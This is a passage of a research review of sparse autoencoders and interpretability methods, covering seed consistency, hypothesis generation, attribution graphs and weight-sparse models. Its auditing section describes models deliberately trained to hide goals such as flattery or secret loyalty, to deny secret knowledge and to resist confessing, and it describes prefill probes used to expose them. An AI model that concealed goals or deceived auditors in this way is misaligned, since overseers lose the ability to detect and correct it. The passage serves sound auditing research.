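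The results also suggest that some tasks depend very little on having the right features. But a canonical dictionary might still do better, since the fully trained SAEs may have been far from canonical. In the synthetic data, three of the four designs found fewer than a tenth of the true features. SAEs also have room to improve on the editing test, where a supervised method reached 0.87 in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. A dictionary with the right features might come closer to that score, but we can't find out by comparing present SAEs with random ones.

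### Training for consistency between runs

Other researchers have tried to make dictionaries closer to unique, so that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn more of the same latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies a penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. It measures consistency with Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule and with two looser measures that use only the decoder. It also uses a filter to identify latents that collapsed during training. The filter matters because the penalty could shrink some latents to nothing. If those were the unstable ones, the remaining latents would agree better between runs even though the SAE had found no new features.

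SAEs can agree across runs without being more useful. If researchers froze the same random directions in every run, the dictionaries would match perfectly, but none of their directions would have been learned from the model. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with frozen directions explained much less of the variance and were worse at editing than SAEs with learned directions. To show that consistency helps, researchers would need to increase it without reducing the number of features the SAEs find, then test the SAEs on tasks that don't themselves measure consistency.

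The improvement is also likely to be small on many tasks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter little to reconstruction and prediction, so training that only made them consistent would barely change the SAE's overall behaviour. Such training could matter more to someone looking for a rare concept that only an unstable latent represents.

Some conclusions may hold even when the latents differ between SAEs. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve equations from physics. For each network, it trains three SAEs with different seeds and matches their latents. It describes their average similarity, about 0.35, as low consistency, meaning that the SAEs have found different but equally valid ways to break down the same activations. Yet when it measures how localised causal effects are, the results are stable between networks trained from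 different seeds. A researcher who only wants to know whether a few latents account for most of an effect may not need the same latents each time. But someone who has labelled one of those latents would still have to find its counterpart, if it has one, in the next SAE.

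## Discovering unknown concepts with a dictionary that is not canonical

Most probing and steering tests start from a concept that a researcher has already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that this is why SAEs have done badly on them. A researcher who wants to know whether a text mentions dogs already has the concept and can use many other methods, such as labelling examples or writing a prompt. But a researcher who wants to know which concepts make people click on a headline has nothing to label yet. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are especially useful for finding unknown concepts like these, because a dictionary supplies a long but manageable list of candidates.

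A concept is unknown in this sense if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it answers the research question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that headlines about surprise attract clicks.

Peng and colleagues' other main example comes from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who used a close relative of SAEs to trace how a language model completes a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model had written any of the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions on the model confirmed it. They also found that when the model added 36 and 59, it combined a latent for adding a number near 40 to one near 50 with a latent for a final digit of 5. Such steps are hard to guess in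 advance, so a researcher would not have known which probes to train.

Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts. They acknowledge that someone could accept the distinction and still think SAEs deserve little attention, if the most important problems involve known concepts.

### Generating hypotheses from labelled text

The best evidence for the position comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method starts with a collection of texts and an outcome for each one, such as a restaurant review and its star rating:

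1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the researchers train a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on those vectors.
2. A regression predicts the outcome from the latents. It has an L1 penalty strong enough to leave only 20 latents with a nonzero weight.
3. GPT-4o compares texts on which each of the 20 latents is more and less active, and proposes labels. The researchers keep the label that best predicts the latent's activity.

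Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks". To test the hypotheses, the researchers used a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark which labels applied to each of a set of texts that the method had not used. They then fit a new regression to measure whether each label still predicted the outcome after controlling for the other 19. Because they were testing 20 hypotheses, they counted one as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0025.

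They used three real datasets. The news site Upworthy had shown visitors different headlines for the same article at random, so the first task was to explain which headline in a pair got more clicks. The others were to explain the star ratings of Yelp reviews and the party of speakers in the US Congress of 2005 to 2007. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset:

| Method | Source of its hypotheses | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total significant |
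| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movva and colleagues' method | SAE latents | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | Neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model that reads labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 of 60 |

A method scores higher on the count if it finds many distinct patterns. The methods were closer when Movva and colleagues measured how well all 20 hypotheses together predicted the outcome. On the speeches, the SAE hypotheses had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.68 for HypoGeniC. On Yelp, HypoGeniC's hypotheses explained 78% of the variance in ratings, compared with 76% for the SAE's. But some of HypoGeniC's best predictors, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating.

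Each baseline could use up to 50 times as much money and time as the SAE method, but other differences favored the SAE method. NLParam and HypoGeniC are so expensive to run that they used at most 20,000 texts, while the SAE method used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. HypoGeniC also ran on GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-4o wrote the SAE method's labels. The difference in data can't explain the result on headlines, where every method could use the full training set and the SAE method's lead was largest.

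The method also found patterns that earlier researchers had missed. Batista and Ross had used a language model to produce five hypotheses about the same headlines and checked them with human annotators. Those five predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant SAE hypotheses raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the earlier five.

Movva and colleagues tested their method on datasets where they knew the right answers, and it beat all three baselines on eight of nine scores. On the ninth, BERTopic's hypotheses about a set of bills from Congress were closer in meaning to the true topics.

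Peng and colleagues report that a similar approach has revealed problems in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In some of this data, raters tended to prefer toxic responses and to mark down ones that stressed environmental sustainability.

### Why the dictionary can have gaps and compounds

In hypothesis generation, the researcher no longer needs a latent's activations once it has a label. Because of feature absorption, a latent for surprise may stay inactive on some headlines about surprise, and a detector built from that latent would miss them. The language model used in the test reads the headlines directly, so it would still mark them as mentioning surprise. If the label does not predict clicks, the researcher discards it.

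Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a hypothesis can lose when a label describes a latent imperfectly. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without something, where the outcome lies between 0 and 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − r) / q

Two percentages measure how well the label fits. One is the percentage of texts activating the latent that match the label, and the other is the percentage of texts matching the label that activate the latent. Here r is the lower of the two, written as a fraction, and q is either the share of texts that don't activate the latent or the share that don't match the label, whichever is smaller.

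For example, suppose a latent is active on 5% of headlines, its label also applies to 5%, and the average outcome is 0.30 higher when the latent is active. If r is 0.9, then δ is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and the label must separate the average outcomes by at least 0.19. If r is only 0.6, δ is about 0.42 and the formula gives no guaranteed separation. The label might still predict the outcome, but only the test on new texts can show this.

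The formula doesn't depend on the rest of the dictionary. A second SAE trained with a different random seed may produce other hypotheses, but this doesn't make the first SAE's hypotheses false. If a latent is missing, the researcher misses a hypothesis. A compound latent such as "French tennis" leads to a narrower hypothesis than the researcher might like, but that hypothesis is still either true or false.

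These hypotheses are also claims about texts and readers, so it doesn't matter whether the latents are the embedding model's own variables. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a related distinction between using SAEs to build an interpretable system for a task and using them to explain an existing model. A researcher could test a colleague's guess the same way as a latent's label, so the SAE only has to supply better candidate hypotheses than other sources do.

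A canonical dictionary might supply even better candidates. Of the 15 significant hypotheses about Yelp reviews, six concern staff or customer service, and some of these are nearly the same. For example, one is about rude or aggressive staff and another is about rude or unprofessional staff. If one feature has split into several latents, it can take up several of the 20 places, which makes the list less useful but not wrong.

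### Hypotheses that pass for the wrong reason

A test on new texts can show that a label predicts an outcome, but not that the label explains the outcome. In the congressional speeches, the strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Senators use it to move business along, and Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so the phrase probably reflects which party was running the sessions rather than Republican views. Testing the label on held-out speeches from the same Congress can't reveal this, because Republicans were in charge during those speeches too.

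*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives another example from earlier research on Congress. Language about national parks predicts a speaker's party because some states have far more public land than others, although the subject is not inherently partisan.

They tested a remedy on collections of bill summaries with known differences. Each pair of collections differed within six subjects. For instance, one collection's health bills might be about mental health and the other's about the drug industry. The researchers wanted to recover only the differences within three social-policy subjects, and they made those subjects progressively rarer in one collection. The table gives F1 scores for how well each method recovered the three differences:

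| Method | Equal shares (50%) | Rarer (35%) | Rarest (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Language model with the subjects supplied | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| SAE latents, ordinary regression | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SAE latents, adjusted regression | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With ordinary regression, the SAE method mostly beat the language model, but it was no better than the random baseline once the relevant subjects became rare. The adjusted regression first subtracts each subject's average from the latents' activations and from the outcome, so it compares health bills only with other health bills. It then gives more weight to rare subjects. When the relevant subjects were rarest, these adjustments more than doubled the score using the same latents. The dictionary therefore already contained useful candidates, but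 the ordinary regression had picked the wrong latents.

However, the adjustment works only if the researcher already suspects that the subject matters. It also assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. If a phrase was typical of Republicans before 2011 and of Democrats afterwards, the researcher would need a different method, which Xu and colleagues also provide.

In other cases, the dictionary itself can cause the mistake. Suppose that 2% of readers click on headlines about embarrassment and 1% click on other headlines, and that surprise has no effect of its own. Suppose also that 80% of headlines about surprise involve embarrassment, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 1.8% of readers will click on headlines about surprise and 1.1% on the others. If an SAE has a latent for surprise but none for embarrassment, the researcher will conclude that surprise attracts clicks,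 and new headlines from the same site will seem to confirm it. An SAE trained with another seed might have a latent for embarrassment, which could lead the researcher to the right explanation. A regression that included both latents would show that surprise has no effect once embarrassment is accounted for.

Even without a better dictionary, the researcher could find the mistake by writing headlines that mention surprise but not embarrassment and showing them to readers at random. But someone who has no reason to think of embarrassment may never run that experiment.

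### Latents for known and unknown entities

Researchers usually test a claim about how a model works by intervening on the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* to study how models recognise the people and things they know about. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

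They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on unknown entities than on known ones, and did the reverse to find latents for known entities. To find latents that worked for all four types of entity, they ranked latents by their lowest score across the types and chose the highest. The best unknown-entity latent was active on three made-up entities: the player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The best known-entity latent was active on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

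The team then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while asking it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. Without steering, the model refused some of them. Amplifying the unknown-entity latent made it refuse almost all of them and, in one example, a question about a well-known player. When the team removed that latent's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Amplifying the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly on average, although it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

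Intervening on the latents also suggested how they work. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Amplifying the unknown-entity latent made these heads attend less to the entity's name.

This result fits both sides of Peng and colleagues' distinction. The team did not know which latents it would find, or that they would affect refusals. But it had chosen the concept in advance and sorted the entities into known and unknown, so it could have used those labels to train a linear probe or calculate a difference-in-means direction. The main steering experiments compare the latents with random latents, not with a direction from the same labels. They show that the latents affect the model's behavior, but not that an SAE was the best way to find such directions.

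A project can also start by discovering unknown concepts and end by detecting known ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes using an SAE to find cues that distinguish AI-written text from human writing, then using the cues as classifiers. Finding the cues is discovery, but once the researchers have named them, the finished detector has to be judged against a probe.

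Intervention can also support a wrong explanation. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments, removing the latent for "short" changed the model's choice of first letter mainly because absorption had mixed the "starts with S" direction into that latent. A researcher who trusted the latent's obvious label might conclude that the model stores the first letter of each word separately. The intervention showed that the latent affected the choice, but it could not show that the label explained why. Because the dictionary was not atomic, the team would have reached this false conclusion if they had not used a probe.

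### Searching text with SAEs or with a language model

A simple alternative to using an SAE is to show a language model the data and ask what stands out. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compared the two approaches. Its co-authors included Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had argued for Google DeepMind's move away from SAEs. The researchers ran every text through the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded each SAE latent's highest activation in that text. The texts could come from any source, including other AI models.

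Researchers looked for what was distinctive about a chatbot by finding SAE latents that were active more often on its responses than on other chatbots' responses to the same prompts. A language model turned the results into at most ten hypotheses, and another checked each one against the responses. The top finding for Grok-4 was that it clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models. On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger differences than hypotheses from two methods that used only language models. Those methods also cost two to eight times as much as the SAE method.

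SAEs were also better than a language model at finding small, unexpected patterns. The researchers added ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, to 990 ordinary ones. They then looked for pairs of latents that often occurred together but whose labels had little to do with each other. This method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answer changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

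A better-designed language-model method removed much of the SAE's advantage. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) adapted Jiang and colleagues' SAE method and compared it with one in which a language model describes how two models' responses to each prompt differ, groups similar descriptions and summarises each group. They gave both methods responses to 1,000 real user prompts and tested the resulting hypotheses on another 500.

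| Models compared | What both methods found | What only one method found, or what both missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Only the language model noticed that average responses had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume that the user is female | Shorter and worse responses | Both missed the assumption about gender |
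| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables in the newer version | Only the SAE explicitly reported more mathematical notation |

The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the SAE's hypotheses were usually more literal, which made some of them misleading. One hypothesis from the language-model method was that the altered Qwen model gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. One SAE hypothesis was that the model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Someone skimming a long list of hypotheses could easily mistake this for a change in style. For Gemini, the language-model method's hypothesis was that the model used more tables, while the SAE method's was that it used more of the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them.

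Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find small details, such as formatting, and language models to find broader changes in behaviour. Their conclusion may differ from Jiang and colleagues' partly because of the improved baseline and partly because of the scoring. Jiang and colleagues mainly scored how much more often a behaviour appeared in one model than in the other. Kempf and colleagues also scored how often a hypothesis applied and how often it identified the right model when it did. Neither way of scoring counts the differences a method missed.

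### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Safety researchers especially want to discover behaviours that a model hides. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a blinded auditing game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden goal. Some teams succeeded by what amounted to a text search, so the game is weak evidence that SAEs have an advantage. Later studies have compared auditing tools more directly.

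*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and the third assumed the user was a particular gender. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret using different tools. The SAE tool listed latents active on the prompt, ranking lower those that were active on most texts. It consistently helped the auditor, but the best tools relied on prefilling the trained model's response with openings such as "My secret is".

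The auditor in these tests knew roughly what to look for. For the model with a secret about gender, the auditor only had to choose between male and female. This puts the task somewhere between detecting a known concept and discovering an unknown one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor much less information. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

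With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three helped much more with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it than with models that had learned it from example conversations. The benefit largely disappeared when the conversation-trained models also had the stronger training against confessing.

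Peng and colleagues' distinction does not predict these results, because the agent did not know the behaviour in advance and SAEs still did poorly. The successful uses of SAEs all have a measure for choosing among latents. Clicks, political parties and differences between two sets of responses each allow a simple calculation to reduce thousands of latents to a few. The agent in AuditBench had no such measure, so it had to decide which of up to 50 active latents for each selected token were suspicious. The latents also came from 50 general prompts, which might not bring out a behaviour as specific as a secret loyalty.

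Sheshadri and colleagues found more generally that a tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent may use the tool too little, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn it into a correct guess. These problems could remain even with a canonical dictionary.

Missing latents may also have contributed to the poor result. AuditBench used Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, which were not trained on the altered models. Jiang and colleagues used a Goodfire SAE for the same layer and found labels for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents, which they suggest may be because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful features. If AuditBench used the same list of labels, the agent may have lacked some of the latents that matter most in an audit. The experiment doesn't show how much of the poor result came from missing latents and how much from the lack of a way to rank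 them. An auditor with access to the original model could rank latents by how much more often they were active in the altered one, but a real auditor may not have a version without the hidden behaviour.

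## Uses that may require canonical features

Gaps in a dictionary matter little to an auditor who has found a suspicious latent and can test it, but a great deal to one who has found nothing. Several other uses also depend on some part of canonicity:

| Use | What the dictionary needs | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showing that a model lacks a feature | Completeness | The feature exists but has no latent |
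| Showing that a feature played no part in an answer | Completeness, and latents that are active whenever their concept is present | The latent stays inactive although the concept is present |
| Showing that removing some latents removed a body of knowledge | Completeness and atomicity | The knowledge survives in a compound latent or in the reconstruction error |
| Explaining how a model reached an answer | Atomicity and some form of uniqueness | Another dictionary gives a different explanation |
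| Reusing labels after training a new SAE | Uniqueness | The labelled latent has no counterpart |

### How often several dictionaries miss the same concept

SAEs trained with different random seeds find partly different latents, so training several SAEs and searching them all is an obvious way to get closer to the complete list that Elhage and colleagues hoped to search.

Suppose that each SAE finds a given concept with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that five SAEs all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. It would take 13 SAEs to bring this below 1%. An auditor will usually want to check for more than one concept. If there are ten such concepts, five SAEs would together find all ten only about 16% of the time.

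The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that SAEs are equally likely to find every concept. Suppose instead that each SAE finds any given concept in one half with probability 0.6 and never finds those in the other half, perhaps because they are too rare in the training data. The average is still 0.3, but all five SAEs will miss a randomly chosen concept just over half the time, and training more of them will barely help. An auditor can't tell which case applies, because nobody can measure the probability of finding a concept that no SAE has found.

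### Latents that miss their own concept

Even if the dictionary has the right latent for a concept, that latent may not activate every time the concept is present. Canonicity concerns only which features are in the dictionary, so anyone who treats an inactive latent as a sign that its concept is absent also needs latents that activate reliably.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably latents activate on texts similar to those that normally activate them. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. The language model never saw a label for the latent, so a bad label could not affect the score.

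They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but some with good labels did not. Of the 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 for predicting their activity, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. A latent for watermelons, for example, would have low sensitivity if it were inactive on many new sentences about watermelons.

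The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the team asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. These raters judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of about a million. It also fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. An auditor who uses a larger dictionary to find more concepts will therefore tend to get less reliable latents.

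A sensitivity of 0.86 means a latent misses about one relevant text in seven. That might be acceptable if the misses were random, since a model that often deceived people would still activate a deception latent most of the time. But absorption makes a latent miss particular kinds of cases. For example, the "starts with S" latent did not activate on the word "short". A deception latent might similarly not activate on any lie about test results.

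The results for rare concepts could be too favorable, because Tian and colleagues left out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and latents that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules excluded 79% of latents in the million-latent dictionaries. The test can also give a high score to a latent that is narrower than its label. If a "harmful request" latent responds only to requests about weapons, the new texts will also be about weapons, and the test won't reveal that the latent ignores requests about fraud.

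### How attribution graphs explain an answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's findings on rhymes and addition. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which others on one prompt.

Most layers of a language model combine attention heads with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The team replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output instead of rebuilding its own input. In the cross-layer version, latents at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

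ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ, a₁ holds the activations of the latents at layer 1, and W_{1→ℓ} holds the directions in which those latents write to layer ℓ.

The team's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the model chose the same next token as the original for about half of the test prompts. The test set left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

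To explain one prompt, the team adds the transcoder's errors back in. It also holds the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at the values they had in the original model. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, and each latent's score is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. A latent s with activation a_s contributes a_s × w to a later latent's score, where w is the strength of the connection between them.

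One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents for writing the first letter of each word, and these activate a latent for writing "DAG".

### What the graphs leave out

Adding back the errors guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The errors appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explanation themselves. For one example prompt, the team could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, they could trace only 37% back to the prompt.

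The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. The word "National" seems to have little influence in the acronym graph, probably because it mainly affects attention.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original model's mechanisms by intervening on latents and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. The predicted influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. The team therefore treats a graph as a source of hypotheses and checks the important ones by intervention, a use that doesn't require canonical features.

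Graphs small enough for people to read leave out even more. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a similar problem in earlier research on how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Circuits of about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But the circuits the researchers interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means the circuit accounts for all of the behaviour.

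### Whether a new dictionary changes the explanation

Different kinds of transcoder can give different explanations of the same answer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model has to name Denmark. A graph made with separate transcoders for each layer includes a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activate one another. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder reduces this chain to latents in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. If the model does work that way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism. The sparsity penalty may encourage this mistake, since one latent that writes to many layers can incur a smaller penalty than a chain of separate latents.

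*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares attribution graphs from SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Li trained TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and tried to reconstruct the graph from one seed using the graph from another. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than predicting no connections.

| Part of the first graph | What Li used from the second SAE | Score |
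| --- | --- | --- |
| All latents | At most one match for each latent | 0.22 |
| All latents | Combinations of latents | 0.57 |
| Active latents | Combinations of any latents | 0.85 |
| Active latents | Combinations of active latents only | 0.47 |

The two SAEs seem to contain much of the same information about how the layers interact, but they divide it up differently. People reading attribution graphs normally look only at the active latents, so they will miss a lot of what the two SAEs share.

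Most of the loss comes from latents that fall just short of being active. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two latents, and the three highest scores are 5.0, 2.1 and 2.0. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, that latent's activation drops from 2.1 to zero and the third latent's jumps from zero to 2.0. The graph now contains a different latent, although the scores hardly changed. Li recovered 73% of the loss in the last row of the table by adding back the 10% of inactive latents closest to the cutoff.

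In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one latent to zero caused such switches at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Li developed a graph that predicts these switches, and it predicted the latents' activations much better than the standard graph did. But in a test on subject-verb agreement, it was worse at predicting the effect on the model's output. When latents switched, the SAE's reconstruction changed by more than the model's activations did, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Some switches in a graph may therefore reflect the SAE's cutoff more than the model.

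These experiments used small models and neighbouring layers, so the same numbers may not apply to Anthropic's transcoders. Some uses of circuits also tolerate a lot of variation. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering directions from SAE circuits. Circuits built from different samples of examples shared only 58% to 77% of the connections found in either, but their steering directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97. This shows how averaging over many latents can make a result stable when the circuit behind it isn't, though the test used the same dictionary throughout, so it doesn't show the effect of training another dictionary from a different seed.

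### Gao's case for full understanding

One possible response to these problems is to look for better units than SAE latents. In December 2025, Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks in his post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post gave his personal view, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team.

Gao argues that understanding a model helps when several explanations fit its behaviour, for instance when it may only be pretending to share its developers' aims. Gao compares this to fixing a program with a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, instead of adding print statements and guessing from a few outputs. Gao also argues that AGI will probably look very different from today's models, so researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will still work on a new kind of model.

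Gao also disputes that ambitious research has no way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted from its written explanation, then check how much worse the model performs. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for measurable progress. A sceptic could instead take the zeros as a sign that full understanding is far away.

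### Training models to be easier to understand

Gao's main example of progress is a method that makes the model itself sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small language models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

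For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Removing the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not do the task equally well without it.

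One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit closes nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This supports Gao's claim that understanding one model can help people predict how others will fail.

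A weight-sparse model needs no dictionary, because its units are its own neurons and connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models. However, some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other roles. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the best models.

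To explain an existing model, the researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed which mark the existing model wrote. But uniqueness is again a problem, because each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, and two sparse models trained from different seeds might explain the same model in different ways. Comparing several sparse models bridged to one existing model would show how much this matters.

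### Decomposing a model's weights

Parameter decomposition splits up an existing model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind, on the grounds that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the method's large memory requirement. Part of the appeal is the hope of finding better units. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that methods based on activations don't yet provide "a canonical way to factor the model itself".

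Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, v, and writes the result along another direction, u. Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few on any input and the others can be removed in any combination, even one chosen by an adversary to do as much damage as possible.

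This last condition discourages feature splitting. Suppose the model has one mechanism for the word "the", and a decomposition replaces it with one piece for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics, each with the full effect of the original. In a physics text, the output is correct if only the physics piece is on. But the mathematics piece is supposed to be irrelevant there, so training will sometimes leave it on, and the combined effect will be too strong.

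The evidence on splitting is encouraging. When the number of available pieces of the weights rose eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all of their extra latents. Of the latents in a small transcoder dictionary, 57% had more than one match in a dictionary eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for the pieces of the weights.

However, the pieces were not the same from one seed to the next. The researchers matched each piece with the most similar one from another run and averaged the cosine similarities:

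| Method | Average similarity between seeds |
| --- | --- |
| Pieces of the weights, u directions | 0.48 |
| Pieces of the weights, v directions | 0.52 |
| Pieces before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

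The last two rows are the closest comparison because those transcoders, like parameter decomposition, are trained on the model's output. Parameter decomposition is slightly more consistent than they are, but less consistent than transcoders trained in the usual way. Many different sets of pieces can evidently have the same number of pieces.

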